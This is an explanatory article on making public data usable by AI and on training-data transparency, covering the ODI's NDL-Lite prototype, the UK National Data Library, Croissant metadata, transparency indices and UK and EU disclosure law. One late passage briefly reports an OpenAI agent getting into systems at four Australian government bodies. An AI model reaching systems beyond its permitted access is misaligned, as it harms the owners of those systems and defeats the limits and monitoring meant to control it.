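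The researchers gave a language model the title, column headings and some sample rows from each of 255 of these datasets, and it wrote a new description for each one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated three queries per dataset. One named the dataset, one described its contents, and one only implied a need for it, such as a question about how police numbers had changed.

The right dataset came first for 73.1% of the 765 queries with the publishers' own descriptions and for 88.7% with the generated ones. Simperl reports this gain of nearly 16 percentage points as an improvement of "about 20%". The gain was much smaller for someone willing to read five results, from 94.4% to 97.6%. An AI agent that takes the first result would benefit more.

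Real people phrase queries less neatly than Gemini does, and a portal with tens of thousands of datasets has many more near-duplicates that can confuse a search. Gan and colleagues also compared the generated text with publishers' own descriptions, some of which were poor, so a careful human author might do as well as the model. Giving a model more information about a dataset does not always improve the description it writes. *Less Is More?* (2026) tested descriptions that a model wrote from titles alone, from titles and column structure, and from both plus sample data. According to Simperl's slides, adding the structure alone often made the prose worse, and adding sample data partly restored its accuracy but did not make it better for human readers.

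### What makes data "AI-ready"?

A dataset with dates in three different formats is still inconsistent, even if it is well described. In spring 2025 the Open Data Institute (ODI) published a framework setting out what publishers should do so that AI systems and their developers can find, read and interpret the published data. The ODI grouped the criteria under three headings, which the table applies to police-recorded crime.

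| Part of the framework | The ODI's criteria | What a crime dataset would need |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Recognised standards, consistent meanings, identifiable imbalances, no identifying details, suitable file formats | The same definition of burglary in every area, in a file that software can read |
| The metadata | Machine-readable format, documentation, technical specifications, origin, legal clarity | A note of which forces supplied the figures, for which years, and under which licence |
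| The infrastructure | Accessible portal, programming interface (API), version control | A way for software to request the latest release and check what has changed |

An update added governance as a fourth heading. The Open Data Institute drew the original criteria from published research, interviews with experts and its staff's experience. The criteria are sensible, but they are not based on measurements of which ones most improve an AI system's answers. They have already influenced policy. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* cites the framework in its own definition.

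### NDL-Lite and the real library

NDL-Lite, the ODI's prototype of the National Data Library, brought together more than 100,000 files (38GB) from six public-sector sources and put them into standard formats. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl describes an agent that combined figures on electric-car charging with transcripts of parliamentary debates. It produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging in under a minute.

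Crime data was harder to use. A search returned releases from separate local authorities, which the agent could not combine into a national picture. One important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk dated from 2018. A newer version existed, but the ODI couldn't get it through the Office for National Statistics API. Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* that when official data was this hard to use, the agents turned to other sources, including news articles and commercial databases.

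Simperl's article doesn't give a rate for this or compare the substitute figures with the official ones, so it is good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of its size. The agents could use economic data from the Office for National Statistics, which had no attached metadata but did have clear titles and consistent formats. Publishers with small budgets might therefore start with titles and formats before producing elaborate metadata.

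The UK government launched its own National Data Library in June 2026 (Wray, *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*). It had set aside over £100 million for the work, and its *National Data Library* (2026) lists the ODI among the organisations whose reports it considered. The work produced a rebuilt data.gov.uk. In a written answer in October 2026, a minister said the site had more than 80 new pages that gather data by topic and over 46,000 other listed datasets (UK Parliament, *Research*, 2026). Members of the public and commercial developers can use most of them immediately, without approval. For the few that need a licence, the library sends users to the publisher, and the government doesn't track how long they wait.

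Lanman and Panayotova (2026), who work on the site, explain in *The National Data Library* that the site links to other organisations' data and does not hold it centrally. More than 30% of the links used to be broken. By November the team had removed 60,818 broken links and repaired others, which cut the share to about 7%. This saves users frustration, but removing a dead link doesn't make the data available again. About 80% of listings arrive automatically from other sites, through software that often garbles details such as when a dataset last changed. The team has begun to redesign it.

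The Open Data Institute (ODI) had hoped for a more ambitious National Data Library. Its *How an AI ready National Data Library would help UK science* described a data institution that would give safe access to data and support AI-driven public services. The current library is mainly a catalogue of open data, and a separate Health Data Research Service, due to be fully operational in 2030, will handle access to health records. NDL-Lite went further than the official library in one respect, because the ODI converted the files themselves.

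### Who gains from open data?

If the government fixed all of this, the largest AI firms would benefit too, as they would from any free pool of data, and the officials who publish the data would have no say in what anyone built. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) heard versions of this objection from 19 senior practitioners, including government officials and staff of Microsoft and Creative Commons. Once a company trains a model on a dataset, the publisher can rarely see what became of the data and may get nothing back. Automated traffic also raises the cost of running a portal. Some publishers may respond by restricting access to important information. The group was small and chosen for its expertise, so the study doesn't show how common these worries are.

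The Open Source Initiative's *Reimagining data for Open Source AI* calls for a move from open data to a "data commons", which would balance openness with the rights and needs of everyone involved. Its proposals cover stewardship, compensation and giving something back.

In her article on NDL-Lite, Simperl wrote that if public data stays poor, British start-ups and universities "will lose out to large, entrenched entities from the US and China". A big company can pay engineers to reconcile dozens of local crime tables, or buy a commercial database instead, while a university team may have to abandon its project. Poor formatting therefore creates an expense that only rich firms can easily afford, and the government could remove it for everyone by fixing the formatting.

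The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* complicates this, because it describes how a team with limited resources built NDL-Lite, largely from open-source tools. Some small organisations can evidently clean public data, though cleaning cannot bring a dataset last updated in 2018 up to date, however rich the organisation. It is also wasteful for every start-up to repeat work that the publisher could do once. But neither the ODI's prototype nor its experiments measured how much start-ups gain from better data compared with large firms, so the reply remains a reasonable prediction.

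It also gives the publisher no say in how its data is used. In the Computer Weekly article, Simperl and Majithia suggested a levy on AI-generated content to fund trusted sources of information, which could return some money to publishers without restricting anyone's use. A publisher that wants to refuse particular uses needs a licence or an access panel, and its data would no longer be open. Such restrictions may be right for a community's recordings of its own language, but for data on smoke alarms or crime totals they would probably hurt small users most, since a large firm can more easily buy a substitute.

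## Can rules about data hold AI developers to account?

Disclosure rules would let developers keep using data but require them to describe it, so that other people can object. In *No data, no AI*, Simperl calls this kind of transparency "essential for oversight and public trust". An office that publishes open data gives up its say over who uses it, but may still want to know who did. So may a novelist whose book helped to train a chatbot, or a patient who received a diagnosis from a model.

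### From a record to a remedy

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that looks for signs of diabetes in eye scans. Nine in ten of its training scans show white patients. Disclosure should protect everyone else in three steps:

1. The company documents where the scans came from, whom they show and how doctors labelled them.
2. A hospital compares this record with its own patients, many of whom are Black or Asian. It tries the model on scans from its own clinic and finds that the model misses the disease more often in those groups.
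3. The hospital refuses to buy the model, a regulator makes the company fix it, or a patient whose disease it missed uses the record in a complaint.

The hospital can use the record to decide what to test and, if the test goes badly, to find a likely explanation. The record doesn't prove that the model is biased. A model can do well on people who were rare in its training data, and a balanced dataset can have bad labels. The third step also needs somebody with the power to act. The ODI accepted this after a tutorial that Simperl helped to teach in 2025, describing data transparency as a foundation for accountability and "not as an end in itself".

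Counts alone may not be enough for the second step. At an ODI workshop in October 2024, participants said that sample sizes and similar figures were a useful foundation, but that they also wanted to know why a developer had included or excluded data and what alternatives it had considered. For example, if the eye-scan company discarded blurred images, and most of them came from old cameras in poor districts, it would have excluded many of the patients who live there. The workshop's 45 guests were civil servants, academics and other specialists, so patients might ask for something different.

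### Which data should a developer describe?

In October 2024 Simperl and Jack Hardinges published a taxonomy of the data that AI uses, because people often talk about training data as if it were a single, unchanging "blob". According to the ODI's *A data for AI taxonomy* (2024), which it revised in February 2025, the data falls into three stages:

- **Developing a model.** This includes the training scans, a smaller "fine-tuning" set that adapts an existing model to a particular job, and test scans that doctors have checked.
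- **Deploying it.** A clinic supplies a new patient's scan, and the model may look up facts in an outside database before it answers.
- **Monitoring it.** This covers logs of how well the model performs, registers of where organisations use it and databases of things that went wrong.

The distinction between training and fine-tuning data matters because a developer can disclose one without the other. The Open Data Institute cites the researcher Margaret Mitchell, who has pointed out that companies that publish anything about their data tend to describe only the fine-tuning data. The larger, messier collections used before fine-tuning are more likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material.

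In *Comments on "A data for AI taxonomy"*, the data specialist Leigh Dodds (2024) objected that the taxonomy mostly describes roles that a dataset can play, not kinds of data. Developers can use Wikidata, a free database of facts, to help label training examples, and a finished model can also query it. The role affects how mistakes can be corrected. Whoever maintains a dataset can fix an error at once in a live database, but has to tell everyone who holds a copy if the error is in a training set. The second version of the taxonomy acknowledges Dodds and drops two labels that he had criticised, though it still lists "reference data" under both development and deployment. The focus on roles is not a serious flaw for accountability, since a regulator needs to know how a particular model used a dataset.

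### Croissant and the chain of custody

A developer could describe all this in a long PDF, which nobody could easily compare with the next developer's. Croissant, the metadata format, puts the description into fields that software can read. Here are some sample entries for an imaginary set of eye scans:

| What the record covers | Sample entry | Standard that Croissant draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Link to the hospital's research licence | schema.org, a vocabulary for describing things on the web |
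| Provenance | Derived from Hospital A's archive; the hospital's data team removed names | PROV-O, for recording origins |
| Permitted use | Non-commercial use | Data Use Ontology (DUO), for consent categories |
| Detailed conditions | May train models; may not pass on the scans | ODRL, for rules about use |
| Known limits | Few patients under 40 | Croissant's own "responsible AI" vocabulary |

Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, added the structured entries on provenance and permitted use. An auditor can now trace a file or a single record back through each processing step to the person or program responsible. The new version also lets publishers link a column to a specialist vocabulary, so that software can identify which disease an abbreviation stands for.

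Simperl co-chairs the Croissant working group at MLCommons, according to the ODI. The ODI co-wrote version 1.1 of Croissant and helped add it to CKAN, a widely used program for running open data portals. Google and others also work on Croissant, so no single field in it should be credited to her.

MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, while the ODI reports more than 800,000 on the Hugging Face platform alone. These figures are impressive for a young format, but they don't show how much information the records contain. The CKAN extension generates metadata automatically from what a portal already has, so if a publisher never recorded where its data came from, the Croissant file won't include that information.

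MLCommons goes too far in calling the new version "an active enforcer of data governance", because an AI agent can read "non-commercial use" and copy the scans anyway unless its developer has programmed it to obey. The label does, however, make it harder to claim ignorance afterwards.

### How much do developers disclose?

In 2024 Simperl's research team at the ODI looked at AI systems that had already caused public concern. Researchers at Stanford had assessed the transparency of ten leading models, and the team repeated the analysis on 54 systems from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The ODI reported that only a minority of the 54 provided identifiable information about their underlying models and data. The team scored the systems that offered at least basic information about their model, and fewer than 40% of these disclosed any given item, such as the size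 or sources of the data. Almost none covered copyright, personal information or licences.

So when one of these systems harms somebody, outsiders usually have no record to check. The sample is not typical of all AI, however. The database depends on news coverage, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, and therefore on what journalists notice. Since every system in the study had been involved in an incident, the study can't show whether secrecy makes incidents more likely.

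The AI Data Transparency Index followed in December 2024, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) lists it among Simperl's work. It rates developers on seven dimensions, which cover matters such as where the data came from, how the developer processed it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer uses standard documents like data cards. For the 22 models in the first round, the ODI rated the developer's transparency as high for five, medium for six and low for eleven.

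A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that it said was cheap to train. Two ODI researchers scored R1 independently, and it rated low on every dimension except data processing, where it rated medium. That put it slightly below OpenAI's GPT-4o, somewhat above Google's Gemini 1.5 and far behind Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but not its data or code. The ODI therefore rejected the description of R1 as open source and said that outsiders couldn't confirm DeepSeek's claims about efficiency or find out whether the company had used competitors' data.

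A developer can get a high rating in the index by documenting its data well, even if the data itself is flawed. The eye-scan company could score well by reporting that nine in ten of its scans show white patients. By contrast, outsiders know almost nothing about R1's data, but anyone with the right computers can test the model's behaviour thoroughly because its weights are public.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but newer ratings are no better. In Stanford's December 2025 index, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 for transparency of all kinds, less than the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators harder to meet, but companies' conduct changed too. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford University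 (2025) called the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training data. DeepSeek scored zero for explaining how it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its statements about web pages, e-books and licensed collections, but these evidently give outsiders little to check.

### What the law asks for

The ODI wants any British AI bill to give data as much prominence as models, with separate reporting for different types of data and particular attention to high-risk models. In 2024 it also asked for mandatory reports in a standard form, so that regulators could compare models. It supported the approach of a private member's bill in the House of Lords, which would have made developers share information about training data with a new AI Authority, obtain informed consent for the data they gathered and undergo audits. The bill lapsed that May.

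Britain chose to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators. Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) found that the country lacked robust, enforceable transparency rules even for the government's own use of AI. On copyright, the 2025 data Act only required ministers to report. When Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments, but breaking such a commitment carries no fine. The government has also been cautious about rules for models themselves. In September 2026, according to the ODI's *The truth is out there*, more than 20 countries, but not Britain, were backing a plan to make companies submit models for safety testing before commercial launch.

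The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since 2 August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the latest models from the French company Mistral. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions.

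Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked again in March and still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They found five from other developers, four of which passed their assessment. Apertus, a Swiss open model, got top marks throughout, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. Small teams can evidently write an adequate summary, so cost is a poor excuse for a company the size of Google. The Commission could not enforce the duty until later in 2026, which probably explains much of the failure to publish, and developers may behave differently once they face a penalty.

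The ODI also commented twice on the EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign. It wanted developers to name the companies that label their data, spell out licences and record all this in machine-readable formats such as Croissant. Small firms could give approximate figures for some items. The ODI had good reason to ask for the labelling companies' names, because without them nobody can check how those companies treat their workers. But it also recommended Croissant, which it helps to write, and other formats might meet the same need.

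### Secrets, lawsuits and unchecked claims

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing details of its training data. A full account of how a dataset was made would help rivals, but not every reader needs that much detail. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, a list of sources mostly helps people to assess rights, whereas anyone who wants to replicate the dataset needs to know how the developer filtered it. A law could require developers to publish the list and give the full account to a regulator in confidence. An authority like the one in the Lords bill could have received it.

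Legal risk is harder to deal with. The ODI cites a Washington Post investigation which found that many companies don't document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that lists a pirated book gives the book's author evidence for a lawsuit, so keeping no list is safer. This is the best argument for making disclosure compulsory, because a duty to keep records would remove that advantage. Because of the same risk, companies will fight the duty or comply as vaguely as they can.

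Somebody then has to check that the records are true. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK. Ten described having to put blind faith in other firms' compliance, and two said auditors face financial pressure to sign it off. Five thought fines were too low or not effective enough, although all five thought they helped at least somewhat. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, so the numbers can't be generalised, but people like them would have to read a supplier's data record and decide whether to believe it.

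Simperl also seems to expect some pressure from the public. If AI were a sandwich or a T-shirt, she writes, "people would not touch it if they knew its supply chain". She may be right, but years of reporting on clothing factories have not stopped people from buying cheap T-shirts. A hospital or a regulator seems more likely than an individual customer to act on a data record, because it has to justify its decisions.

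### Harms that a data record misses

Even a complete and accurate record of training data can't show how a model will behave. Two developers can train on the same scans, make different technical choices and end up with models that fail on different patients. The ODI concedes that transparency is no "silver bullet" but calls it "a prerequisite" for informed decisions and for measures such as regulation. That is too strong for the eye-scan model, since a regulator could demand accuracy figures for each ethnic group without seeing the training data. The claim is much closer to the truth for copyright and privacy, because outsiders can rarely work out from a model's answers what data it was trained on. That is why Majithia and Simperl had to use unlearning experiments.

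In its comments on the EU code, the ODI also claimed that systemic risks in AI are "largely in the data", but an incident reported in its own newsletter is a counterexample. *Scope creep* reported in autumn 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into systems at four Australian government bodies in June, including a portal for health statistics. A list of the agent's training data would have given the Australians little warning. Limits on what the agent could reach and closer monitoring while it worked would have been more useful.

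Data rules also do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can clone a voice with a model whose developer licensed and documented every recording. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) lists human misuse, inaccuracy and heavy use of resources among the sources of harm from AI, alongside biased training data. Data rules could help with some of these after harm has occurred, through the monitoring stage of Simperl and Hardinges's taxonomy. Scotland, for example, has a mandatory register of AI in the public sector. If the eye-scan model turned out to miss diabetes in Black patients, a regulator could use a register like that to find out which hospitals to contact.
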